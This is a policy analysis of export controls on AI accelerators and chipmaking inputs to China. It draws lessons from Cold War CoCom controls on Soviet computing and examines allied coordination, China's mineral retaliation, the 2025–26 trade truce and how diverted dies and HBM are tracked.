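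Over five years, an HBM ban weakens as the target learns to make its own memory. In an invented example, a country has enough logic dies and packaging for 5 million accelerators a year and can import all the HBM it needs. An HBM ban leaves it with domestic memory for 1 million, and it doubles that supply every year. A control on the tools for making HBM would cut this growth to 30 per cent a year. The table shows the resulting output in millions of accelerators.

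| Controls | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| HBM tools only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| HBM only | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| HBM and HBM tools | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 16 |

The tool control removes no accelerators by itself, because the country can import memory. Adding it to the HBM ban doubles the number of accelerators removed, though it makes no difference in the first year. The tool control also has to slow growth substantially. If it cut growth only from 100 to 70 per cent a year, the two controls together would remove about 9.5 million accelerators, little more than the HBM ban alone.

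A second layer of controls is worth adding when it makes the first restricted input harder to replace and the government cares about results several years away. If the second input is already in surplus, restricting it is useful mainly in case the target solves its first shortage sooner than expected.

For China, the best combination of controls over five years is probably a ban on HBM, plus restrictions on the tools for making it and on the parts Chinese toolmakers need. EUV machines should stay restricted, because chip performance may become Huawei's main limit from 2028 and the ban affects few civilian products. The case for a country-wide ban on immersion DUV machines is weaker. SMIC and CXMT need these machines to expand, but so do makers of ordinary chips, and controls on particular companies would avoid some of the harm to those makers.

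## What Cold War controls on computers and microelectronics achieved

Long before AI chips existed, governments had to choose between restricting products and restricting the means of making them. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet Union and other communist countries, and by the 1970s computers were the most common subject of dispute. Those 45 years are the longest test of technology controls so far, though the Soviet economy differed from China's in several ways that affect the comparison.

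### CoCom

The allies worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began operating on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had 15 by the end of 1953, including West Germany and Japan. Spain and Australia joined later, bringing the total to 17. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, listed all 17 during George H. W. Bush's presidency.

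The committee's members had no treaty and probably no written agreement, according to *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress. No government had a legal duty to follow the committee's decisions, and the committee could not punish one that ignored them. It also worked in secret, which suited several governments because a public debate at home might have forced them to withdraw.

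CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear items, and industrial goods that could also have military uses. Members argued mainly over the industrial list. Its strictest part covered goods that no member would sell to a communist country without the others' permission. That part grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958 and had about 150 in the 1970s.

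A government could ask for an exception to let one of its firms make a particular sale. Representatives met weekly in Paris to consider these requests, and every member had to agree, so the United States could block its allies' sales. New controls also required unanimity, which meant any ally could block them. The committee rarely refused a request. In 1977 it approved 836 and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up well over half of it. American firms were behind almost half the requests, largely because they led the world in computers. The United States therefore asked for exceptions more often than any other member, even though it pressed hardest for strict controls.

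Washington's early influence came largely from aid. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with the East was worth only about $1.8 billion. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2 billion and that trade had grown to about $2.5 billion. Under US law, Washington could cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, but it never did.

### The Bucy report

In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed a different way to decide what to control. Its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, became known as the Bucy report after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Four groups of executives and officials studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and all four concluded that knowing how to design and manufacture a product mattered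 far more than the product itself. A country could rarely work out how to make a chip from a finished one, but once it learned the process it could go on to improve it, and the seller could never take the knowledge back.

The task force wanted strict controls on three kinds of export:

1. Detailed design and manufacturing instructions, especially when the seller also taught the buyer how to use them.
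2. "Keystone" equipment for making, inspecting or testing products.
3. Products that came with extensive instructions for operating, adapting or maintaining them.

A keystone machine is the one special machine a factory needs to complete a production line for a strategic product, when it can get all the others from ordinary suppliers. It is closer to a chokepoint than to a binding stage, because it is defined by how unusual the machine is, not by what currently limits output. The task force thought that computer-controlled manufacturing and test equipment often fitted this description.

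The task force also ranked 17 ways of passing on technology. The most effective were factories that the seller built and handed over ready to run, licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures. The least effective were trade exhibits, sales brochures and products sold without detailed manuals. The task force therefore argued that officials could stop controlling most products and focus on the few dangerous transactions, while still restricting any product whose performance made it militarily useful in itself. It also said officials should give little weight to a buyer's promise about how it would use a product. Bucy and several colleagues worked for companies that stood to gain from freer product sales, but those companies also gave up possible income from selling know-how.

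The task force did not expect any control to last indefinitely. When a technology advanced in small steps, the lagging country would catch up as knowledge spread, so a control could only delay that country. A breakthrough was easier to protect because few people understood it at first.

Policy followed the Bucy report only in part. By January 1979 the Pentagon had named 15 broad areas of critical technology, including large computers and chip manufacturing. The Export Administration Act of 1979 then required a detailed list of critical technologies, in three categories that closely matched Bucy's. OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) found that this list had grown so long that some people called it the "Modern Technologies List". The Defense and Commerce Departments had agreed to adopt only selected parts. Some European governments objected that their laws let them control equipment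 but not know-how. The Bucy report had proposed freeing most products in return for stricter control of know-how, but the Reagan administration wanted to restrict more products as well.

### Thresholds that went out of date

CoCom reviewed its industrial list every few years. For computers it relied partly on performance limits, such as a "processing data rate" that measured how many bits a machine could process in a second. A fixed limit of this kind goes out of date quickly. Suppose that CoCom sets it at ten times the speed of an ordinary office computer, and that the speed of office computers doubles every two years. They reach the limit after

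2 × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6 years.

If computer speeds double every 18 months, a controlled computer takes only five years to become one that shops sell by the thousand. Officials then have to control a machine that smugglers can buy anywhere.

By the early 1980s the controls covered home computers. In July 1984 CoCom's members agreed to stop controlling many of the simplest personal computers while tightening the rules on powerful minicomputers, software and digital telephone exchanges. This agreement followed the Bucy report's logic fairly well, because it gave up goods that officials could no longer control and concentrated on those they could, but it came eight years after the report. The members relaxed the computer limits again in 1990 and replaced the industrial list with a much shorter "core list" in 1991.

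### Soviet copies of IBM and DEC computers

Soviet engineers were close behind the Americans in the early 1950s. One of the first Soviet digital computers began working less than a year after a comparable American machine. OTA compared the dates when American computers first reached customers with the dates when Soviet factories began making similar ones.

| American computer | Similar Soviet computer | Soviet production began | Lag in years |
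|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 650 | Ural 1 | 1955 | 1 |
| IBM 702 | Ural 4 | 1962 | 7 |
| IBM 1620 | Nairi 1 | 1964 | 4 |
| IBM 7094 | BESM-6 | 1966 | 4 |
| IBM 360 series | Ryad series | 1972–73 | 6 to 8 |

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began to model its computers on American ones. It first tried to copy the design of an IBM computer family introduced in 1965, but stopped after building a few machines. It then joined five East European countries in developing the Ryad series, which appeared in late 1972. The engineers built computers that worked the same way as IBM's and could run IBM's operating software with minor changes, though they didn't copy the machines part by part. Even with a finished design to follow, they took as long as IBM had taken to develop the original.

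Copying IBM computers reduced the risk of failure and gave the Soviet bloc access to a large body of software, but it also meant waiting for IBM to release each new generation. Manufacturing remained a separate problem, as one would expect from the Bucy report. IBM introduced its first magnetic disk drive in 1956, but Soviet computers did not regularly come with disk storage until 1973, and Soviet memory and printers were still well behind at the end of the 1970s.

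Soviet and East European engineers also copied smaller computers from the American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Their SM series included machines compatible with DEC's PDP-11 and later with its VAX. DEC's engineers knew about the copying, and they etched one 1980s VAX chip with a joke in Russian about stealing the very best.

Legal purchases were small. Western companies sold the Soviet Union about $150 million worth of computers between 1972 and 1977, including $44 million worth from the United States. OTA found only one Soviet order for a factory to make computer equipment, a Japanese plant for minicomputer memory.

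### Covert purchases

The CIA reported in April 1982 that the Soviet Union ran a large and well-planned national programme to acquire Western technology. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's deputy director, told the Senate that Soviet and East European intelligence services accounted for about 70 per cent of the military gains that the CIA traced to Western technology. The Office of Technology Assessment inferred that better licensing decisions could affect only a minority of the gains. The 70 per cent figure includes what the intelligence services collected openly, so it doesn't measure theft alone.

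Chipmaking equipment was an important Soviet target. In the late 1970s a network run by Werner Bruchhausen, a West German businessman, bought such equipment in California through front companies and sent it east through West Germany. American customs officers eventually replaced the contents of one shipment with sand and let it continue to Moscow. In 1983 Swedish and West German officers seized parts of a VAX computer system that had travelled through South Africa. The CIA's 1982 report estimated that the chipmaking equipment and know-how the Soviet Union had acquired, legally and illegally, could meet all of its military's needs for high-quality chips. This estimate of potential output is little evidence of how well Soviet factories used the equipment.

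Covert buying had lasting disadvantages. A factory that had smuggled in a machine could not call the manufacturer for repairs, training or advice. OTA added that a country that stole a design without building up its own research would also have to steal the next design.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed in 1981 to sell a Leningrad shipyard four large milling machines that could cut the complex curves of ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. CoCom banned the sale of machines this capable, so Toshiba Machine's export papers described a simpler model. The shipyard received the machines in 1982 and 1983.

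The controls failed at every stage before delivery. Japanese officials accepted the false description, and no other CoCom member noticed. In December 1985 an employee of the trading company that had helped arrange the sale wrote to CoCom about it. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and believed its denials. They began a serious investigation only after American officials pressed them with further evidence. The case became public in March 1987.

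The political consequences were harsher than the court sentences. Two Toshiba Machine employees received suspended prison sentences, and the company paid a small fine. The chairman and president of its parent, Toshiba, resigned. In 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years and excluded both parent companies from US government contracts. Japan raised its maximum penalties and hired more licensing staff.

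The sale probably sped up an existing Soviet effort to make submarines quieter and so harder to track. American officials blamed the machines for the quieter submarines, but Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines could have affected them. The case also shows how much CoCom depended on each member's own inspectors, since a buyer needed only one government that checked its exports carelessly.

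### How much of the Soviet lag came from the controls

In 1987 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Balancing the National Interest*. The report found that the West was five to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. That lead isn't enough to show that the controls caused it.

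There is good evidence that Soviet planning was a major cause of the gap in computing. In the United States, companies such as IBM worked closely with the businesses that used their computers and learned from their complaints. Soviet designers had almost no such contact, and factory managers often had no reason to adopt new technology. OTA thought that the Soviet military could have closed the gap in the early 1960s by moving resources into computers, but it apparently chose not to.

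CoCom approved nearly 20 times as much trade by value under exceptions to its controls in 1977 as in 1967, yet the Soviet lag in computers had not shrunk. This suggests that the controls were not the main cause of the lag, but the evidence is weak because imports remained tiny. The Soviet Union was short of Western currency to pay for them, and it preferred not to rely on foreign suppliers for such an important technology.

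The controls probably did more to stop the Soviet Union from catching up by buying Western technology. OTA found that Western governments often blocked sales of the systems the Soviet Union found hardest to make, and it expected Soviet purchases to rise sharply if governments allowed those sales. The Soviet Union also bought some equipment covertly because it could not buy it legally.

The Defense Department estimated that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the technology the controls denied it, and that the United States would have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up. Both US figures are exactly 14.6 times the corresponding Soviet savings, so the department seems to have multiplied one uncertain estimate by a fixed number. It also helped run the controls, which gave it an interest in a high figure.

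OTA reached a more modest conclusion in 1983. It found no proof that the Soviet Union had obtained any Western technology that it could not have developed itself, given enough time and money. OTA considered a control successful if it made the technology slower and more expensive to get. The Academies' committee added that the West could keep its lead only by continuing to advance, which required scientists and companies in allied countries to exchange information freely.

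The political scientist Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) distinguishes a strategic embargo, which covers goods of military value, from economic warfare, which aims to weaken the whole economy. The allies were usually willing to support a strategic embargo but not economic warfare, and Mastanduno argued that CoCom worked best when Washington set a consistent example. The figures on exceptions fit his account of the 1970s, when the United States did not set one. In 1991, the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* recommended that the allies move towards lifting controls on civilian sales to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe if they could verify how buyers used the goods. CoCom closed in March 1994.

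### What changes when the target is China

The Chinese market is far larger than the Soviet one was. In 1977 Western companies sold the Soviet Union $28 million worth of computers, or roughly $150 million in today's money. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips in one quarter of 2026. Western computer makers lost few sales by obeying CoCom, whereas chip and tool companies now have a strong reason to oppose controls. A large market also helps Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which can sell to many domestic customers and learn from them. The lack of such customers was an important cause of the Soviet lag, so the same controls would probably hold China back by fewer years than they did the Soviet Union.

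China is also much more closely tied to the world economy than the Soviet Union was. It has the foreign currency to buy whatever its suppliers are allowed to sell, and its fabs bought hundreds of DUV machines before governments restricted the best ones. Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, which Soviet institutes could not do on any useful scale. Skilled people also move more freely. The Bucy report warned in 1976 that Americans might work as consultants for communist countries' factories, and former ASML engineers have since helped to build China's EUV prototype. Controls on know-how therefore matter at least as much as they did then, but are harder to enforce.

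Supplier concentration is the main advantage governments have today. In the 1970s the Soviet Union could look for computers in the United States, Britain, France or Japan, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland were alternative sources for some other goods on CoCom's lists. Now one company makes EUV machines and three make nearly all HBM. A coalition can control these products with fewer members than CoCom had, but it must keep the government that has authority over a sole supplier.

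The allies did not always act together on export controls, even with CoCom as a standing committee. Trade with the East mattered more to Western Europe and Japan than to the United States, as OTA noted in *The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies*. In 1962 the United States wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. It expected Britain to block the proposal in CoCom, so it took it to NATO instead. West German companies had to cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling pipe. The Soviet Union expanded its own pipe production, and the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year.

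A second attempt, in 1982, looks more like the foreign direct product rule. After Poland declared martial law, the Reagan administration banned foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from selling the Soviet Union oil and gas equipment, even under existing contracts. European manufacturers had planned to use General Electric parts in turbines for a new gas pipeline. France and Britain nevertheless ordered their companies to deliver. Washington imposed sanctions on several European firms, then lifted them in November. By contrast, TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips when the United States told it to in 2020. Dependence on American technology lets Washington threaten foreign suppliers, but the threat works much better when their own governments don't oppose it.

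No committee like CoCom now coordinates controls on China. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, keeps common control lists, but its members cannot veto one another's exports, and Russia is a member. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have had to align their chip controls outside it.

CoCom mostly judged whether a particular item would help the Soviet military, although OTA warned that selling 5,000 computers was different in kind from selling five. AI hardware controls, by contrast, mainly concern total computing power. A few hundred smuggled accelerators make little difference to a country that already has the equivalent of two million H100s, so a ban on chips can work fairly well even if some get through. But four milling machines were enough to equip a shipyard, and a ban on such rare machines can fail after a handful of sales, particularly if the buyer learns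 to copy them.

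## Keeping allies aligned and limiting retaliation

A control on one stage needs fewer governments than CoCom had, but which governments it needs depends on the stage. South Korea matters most for HBM, the Netherlands and Japan for fab tools, and Taiwan for fabrication and packaging. China can pressure any of them, and the United States, by withholding minerals their industries need.

### Which governments each stage needs

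| Stage | Most important foreign government | Others that could weaken the control |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | South Korea | None with a large share |
| Lithography machines | The Netherlands | Japan, which also makes DUV machines, and Germany, which makes key parts |
| Etching and deposition tools | Japan | South Korea and Singapore |
| Logic fabrication | Taiwan | South Korea, through Samsung's foundry |
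| Packaging | Taiwan | South Korea |

Restricting HBM requires the smallest coalition. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce 97 per cent of it, according to AI Frontiers, so the United States and South Korea can together restrict nearly all of the supply.

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and has tightened its rules several times under American pressure. ASML now depends less on China, whose share of its sales fell from 29.1 per cent in 2025, as Zhang reported, to 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33 per cent for 2025, possibly because that figure leaves out servicing.

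Japan has aligned its tool controls with the American ones, but its law gives it less power to restrict sales to a particular company. Japan's largest toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, gets 45 per cent of its revenue from China, according to AI Frontiers. That figure may be out of date. China's share of sales at Lam Research, an American competitor, fell from 43 to 35 per cent in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026).

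South Korea had not matched the American controls on chipmaking tools by December 2024. BIS therefore required Korean toolmakers to get US licences until Seoul adopted equivalent rules, as Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* explains. Samsung and SK Hynix also own large memory fabs in China that use American tools, so both Washington and Beijing can put pressure on them.

BIS left Taiwan off both of its lists of exempted partners, so Taiwanese toolmakers need US licences whatever Taiwan's government does. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of buyers that exporters need a licence to supply. TSMC and Samsung generally obey new American rules quickly. Within days of the November 2026 rule, both had reportedly stopped some deliveries to Chinese customers while they applied for licences, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries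 To Chinese Customers*. The pause also affected phone chips, and TSMC makes processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) adds that TSMC held up orders from designers outside China, though the company has not confirmed this. A foundry that obeys the rules can still miss a disguised customer, as TSMC did when it made 2.9 million dies for Huawei.

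### How a partial control fails

Suppose a Chinese memory maker buys 60 etching tools a year from American firms and 40 from Japanese firms (the numbers are invented). If the United States bans the American sales and the Japanese firms increase theirs to 80, the American firms lose 60 sales a year, but the memory maker gets only 20 fewer tools.

The United States faced this problem with CXMT, which BIS left out when it expanded the Entity List in December 2024. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to heavy Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron. Another possible reason, suggested by Rhodium Group, is that BIS expected its new controls on etching tools to be enough to hold back CXMT's HBM. American toolmakers also sold to CXMT, so Tokyo Electron was probably not the only company that wanted it left off.

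If BIS had listed CXMT without Japan's agreement, Lam and Applied Materials would have needed licences while Tokyo Electron could have kept selling many of the same tools. Washington avoided that outcome by leaving all three fairly free to sell. CXMT used the time to buy equipment, probably enough to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers.

A restricted company can also fill the gap from its foreign factories. CSIS compared the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China with exports of such tools from the United States. The exports equalled about 62 per cent of the sales in 2021 and 32 per cent in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way round controls that covered only goods shipped from the United States. The December 2024 rule was partly meant to stop this.

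Delay also undermines a control by giving buyers time to stockpile. If a buyer expects a control and orders m times its normal amount for t months, it builds up (m − 1) × t months of extra supply. For example, tripling its orders for six months gives it an extra year's stock.

The United States announced its tool controls in October 2022, but the Netherlands and Japan did not restrict exports of their best tools until 2023. Rhodium Group found that the average price of China's imported lithography machines rose by more than 200 per cent between early 2022 and early 2024. The average price of ASML's non-EUV machines worldwide rose by only about 20 per cent, so Chinese fabs must have switched to much more advanced models. The trend peaked in the second half of 2023 and levelled off after the Dutch and Japanese rules came in.

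The US government itself caused the delay in restricting HBM. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese firms bought 6 million Samsung stacks during the nine months when the US hinted at a ban, then another 7 million in the one-month grace period before exporters had to comply with the December 2024 ban. Those 7 million stacks are enough for 700,000 Ascend 910C chips even if a fifth of the packages fail. Huawei made only about 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025.

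AI Frontiers recommends issuing future controls with almost no notice, even if some allies have not agreed. That is good advice for HBM, because American rules already apply to all three large suppliers. It is riskier for tools, because if the United States acts before Japan or the Netherlands is ready, their companies gain the sales that American companies lose.

### The threat to apply US rules to allied firms

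Washington can press a slow ally by claiming jurisdiction over its companies' products, then offering an exemption once the ally adopts equivalent rules. In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to foreign-made advanced lithography machines with any American content. Rhodium Group says the aim was to make the Netherlands restrict more DUV machines. The pressure seems to have worked. According to amuse on X, the Dutch updated their controls in September 2024 and took over the licensing of two ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from the United States.

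The threat has since drawn more opposition from allies. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government calls the proposed MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. According to Zhang, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that he was working to stop the bill. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December, and the European Union has also objected.

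Washington most needs Dutch help with restricting servicing. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so another ban on sales would have little effect on them at first. IO+ expects yields in Chinese fabs to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stops maintaining its machines. That estimate is uncertain, but if it is right, a Dutch servicing ban would limit output more than a ban on new machines for the first few years.

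Using American jurisdiction too often can also weaken it. CSIS's industry sources said Chinese customers were already requiring toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States. An allied company that redesigned its tools without American parts could eventually escape the rules. This would be hard under the December 2024 rule, which can cover a tool that contains a single chip made with American equipment, but each threat to apply American rules gives companies more reason to try.

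### China's leverage in minerals

China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It is also the largest producer of germanium. Industry uses these materials in semiconductors, satellites and weapons. Gallium gives Beijing much more leverage than antimony, since other countries mine almost two-thirds of the world's antimony.

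These minerals are easier to replace than EUV machines or HBM. Rhodium Group notes that producing them takes less capital and expertise than producing advanced technology, but that the United States and its partners would still need time to build their own supply. Fishman estimated that this would take at least three to five years for rare earths. China's leverage is therefore strong now and will probably weaken in the 2030s if other governments pay for new producers.

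Beijing responded to the December 2024 rule within 24 hours by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Within a week or so it opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia. Its new export rules copied American methods by claiming jurisdiction over foreign goods that contain Chinese materials or technology. Rhodium Group read this partly as a warning to Japan and the Netherlands that following Washington could bring similar restrictions on them. Rhodium doubted that China could enforce such rules abroad, because Chinese inspectors would need the cooperation of the governments China was trying to punish.

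An ally can also face Chinese retaliation after Washington and Beijing reach a truce. The mineral ban that China suspended applied only to shipments to the United States. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* says it is unclear whether Beijing will offer Japan similar relief from its rare-earth restrictions. Whatever prompted those restrictions, Japan has less reason to give up Tokyo Electron's Chinese sales if a U.S. truce leaves them in place.

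### The trade truce of 2025 and 2026

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Restricts HBM and more fab tools | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Announces worldwide tariffs | Restricts seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Issues the Affiliates Rule | Widens its rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspends the wider rare-earth controls and the mineral ban |
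| November 2026 | Extends the suspension to 10 January 2027 and restricts remote access to chips | Extends its suspensions to 10 and 27 January 2027 |

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to exchange these suspensions in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The Straits Times says China's export controls helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war.

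The Affiliates Rule would have closed a large gap in the Entity List, which allows a listed company to keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule adds together the stakes of listed companies, so it would cover a firm that is 30 per cent owned by one and 20 per cent owned by another, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026).

The bans on HBM and advanced tools stayed in force throughout. BIS reportedly considered listing CXMT in May 2025, and AI Frontiers suggests that BIS dropped the idea for similar diplomatic reasons. On this evidence, China's leverage over minerals has been more effective at preventing new controls than at removing existing ones.

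No suspension lapsed in November 2026. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced on 24 September that the truce would continue for two more months. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS published its extension of the Affiliates Rule suspension on 9 November, one day before the rule would have returned. The same day, China extended its suspension of controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of measures against 16 American organisations on its export-control list. On 24 November, China extended the pause in its mineral ban to 27 January, 17 days after the truce ends.

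Both governments can quickly restore their restrictions. The Affiliates Rule returns after 10 January unless BIS acts again. China still requires licences for the minerals and never lifted its ban on exports to American military users (Voice of America, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

Washington issued its rule on remote access to AI chips on 16 November despite the truce, just as Trump set out to meet Xi in Shenzhen (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the rule violated what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures, but eight days after the rule came out, it extended the mineral pause. Beijing may have been waiting to see how strictly BIS would enforce the rule, or saving its minerals as leverage in the tariff dispute. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent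 tariff on Chinese goods.

### Whether lost Chinese sales weaken research

Toolmakers argue that controls reduce their Chinese sales, which pay for the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese competitors. CSIS tested whether controls reduce those sales and found that from 2016 to 2024 the Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA grew faster every year than their revenue elsewhere. Sales at ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of test equipment, also grew faster in China than elsewhere.

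Controls up to 2024 therefore did not shrink toolmakers' total sales in China, but stricter ones could still hurt them. CSIS attributes the strong sales to Chinese fabs buying early because they expected tighter rules. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive predicted that these fabs would soon buy less while they absorbed the machines they already had. The strong sales may therefore include purchases that would otherwise have been made in later years.

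China's share of Lam's sales has since fallen, but the value of its sales there has risen. Lam earned $2.89 billion in China in the quarter to September 2026, or 35 per cent of its revenue, which implies a total of about $8.3 billion. A year earlier, China accounted for 43 per cent of a total of about $5.3 billion, or roughly $2.3 billion. Over the same period, Lam's sales elsewhere rose from about $3 billion to $5.4 billion. Lam says American rules have cost it Chinese revenue, and it may well have sold more without them, but it has more money for research than it had a year earlier.

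In 2024, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts that the company forecasts its sales from world demand for wafers, and that it doesn't matter which country makes them. If a control stops a Chinese fab from making advanced chips, a fab in Taiwan or the United States can buy the machines and make the chips instead. Foreign fabs are less likely to do this for older chips, because many firms are wary of investing in them for fear of Chinese overcapacity, as CSIS notes. A ban on most immersion DUV machines would therefore probably cost ASML more sales than the ban on EUV machines has.

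Dassen has since warned that a full servicing ban would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. Operating income is calculated after research spending, so if his estimate assumes that this spending stays the same, ASML could lose all its Chinese servicing work, keep its whole research budget and still have more than four-fifths of its operating income. Its shareholders would bear the loss, unless the company cut research to protect them.

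The argument is stronger when a control is partial. If Tokyo Electron takes the sales that Lam gives up, Lam has less to spend on research than its competitor, but the allies together lose little. If Naura or another Chinese toolmaker takes them, the money pays for Chinese research instead. Continued sales would not necessarily prevent that. According to CSIS, the Chinese flash-memory maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers in 2019, assigning more than 800 people to the work full-time. No significant American control applied to YMTC then, but it had seen the United States cut ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018.

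## Enforcing a control and tracking hardware

Even when allied governments agree on a control, officials have to detect buyers who evade it. This is harder at stages with more items to track, and making a million accelerators a year takes a handful of lithography machines but millions of memory stacks.

### How many items officials would have to track

Suppose a country makes a million working accelerators a year, each with two logic dies, as in Huawei's Ascend line. The count starts from these finished accelerators and works backwards.

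1. **Servers.** With eight accelerators in each, there are 125,000 servers.
2. **HBM stacks.** At six to eight per accelerator, the finished products contain 6 million to 8 million stacks. If a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch AI estimates for Huawei, the packaging lines use 7.5 million to 10 million.
3. **Logic wafers.** With the same failures, packaging needs 2.5 million working dies. At Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate, a wafer gives about 14 dies of the size in the Ascend 910C or 50 of the size in the newer Ascend 950. The country therefore needs about 180,000 wafers for the older chip or 50,000 for the newer one.
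4. **Lithography machines.** Assume that each wafer needs 40 exposures on an immersion DUV machine, and that a machine averages 150 exposures an hour over the year, including downtime. One machine then handles about 33,000 wafers a year, so the country needs two to six machines.

The assumptions in the last step are round numbers, but even if each machine did half as much work, a dozen would be enough.

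| Item | Number for a million accelerators a year | Bulky? | Serialised? | Serviced by its maker? | Recognisable after resale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | 2 to 6 | Yes, each fills a room | Yes | Yes, usually from installation onwards | Yes |
| Logic wafers | 50,000 to 180,000 | No, a carrying case holds 25 | Usually, by the foundry | No | Only in a laboratory, once the dies are in packages |
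| HBM stacks | 6 million to 10 million | No | Yes, electronically | No | Only by testing or opening the package |
| Accelerators | 1 million, in 125,000 servers | Servers are, chips aren't | Yes | Partly, through warranties and software | Yes, if an inspector can reach them |

HBM is the hardest of these to track physically. Each stack measures 110 square millimetres, so the 800 stacks in a hundred Ascend 910Cs would cover about one and a half sheets of A4 paper.

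Failing to catch a single diverted item matters most when the item is a manufacturing tool, as it did with the milling machines sold to Leningrad. One diverted lithography machine could support production of about 180,000 Ascend 910Cs a year if the fab had everything else it needed, while a diverted server contains eight accelerators.

Knowing where a chipmaking machine is doesn't always reveal who benefits from it. ASML's engineers, for example, may know a machine's exact location without knowing whose chips it makes. Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of shell companies around Huawei's fabs, and suggest that more than $30 billion of imported chipmaking tools may have been diverted. They add that Japan and the Netherlands have no re-export controls comparable to the American ones, so a restricted tool can reach China through a third country.

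### How dies and memory got past the controls

Huawei obtained its 2.9 million TSMC dies through an intermediary. An order of that size would have taken about 36,000 wafers even if every die had worked, so TSMC could hardly have overlooked the order, but it failed to establish whose chips it was making.

A foundry can learn a good deal from a chip's design, since few products other than accelerators combine a very large die with circuits for HBM. Regulators should therefore make foundries treat such a design as suspect until the customer proves otherwise, which is roughly what BIS has required since January 2025. In September 2025, however, Patel and colleagues still believed that TSMC was making network switches for Huawei through shell companies, and that Huawei had also had data-centre processors made there. Those products look less like accelerators, so a rule based on the design of AI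 chips could miss them.

The largest loss of HBM to China came from legal sales. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million stacks there in the four weeks between the announcement of the December 2024 ban and its compliance deadline. That was more than ten times the monthly average of the previous nine months, and AI Frontiers values the stacks at more than $1 billion.

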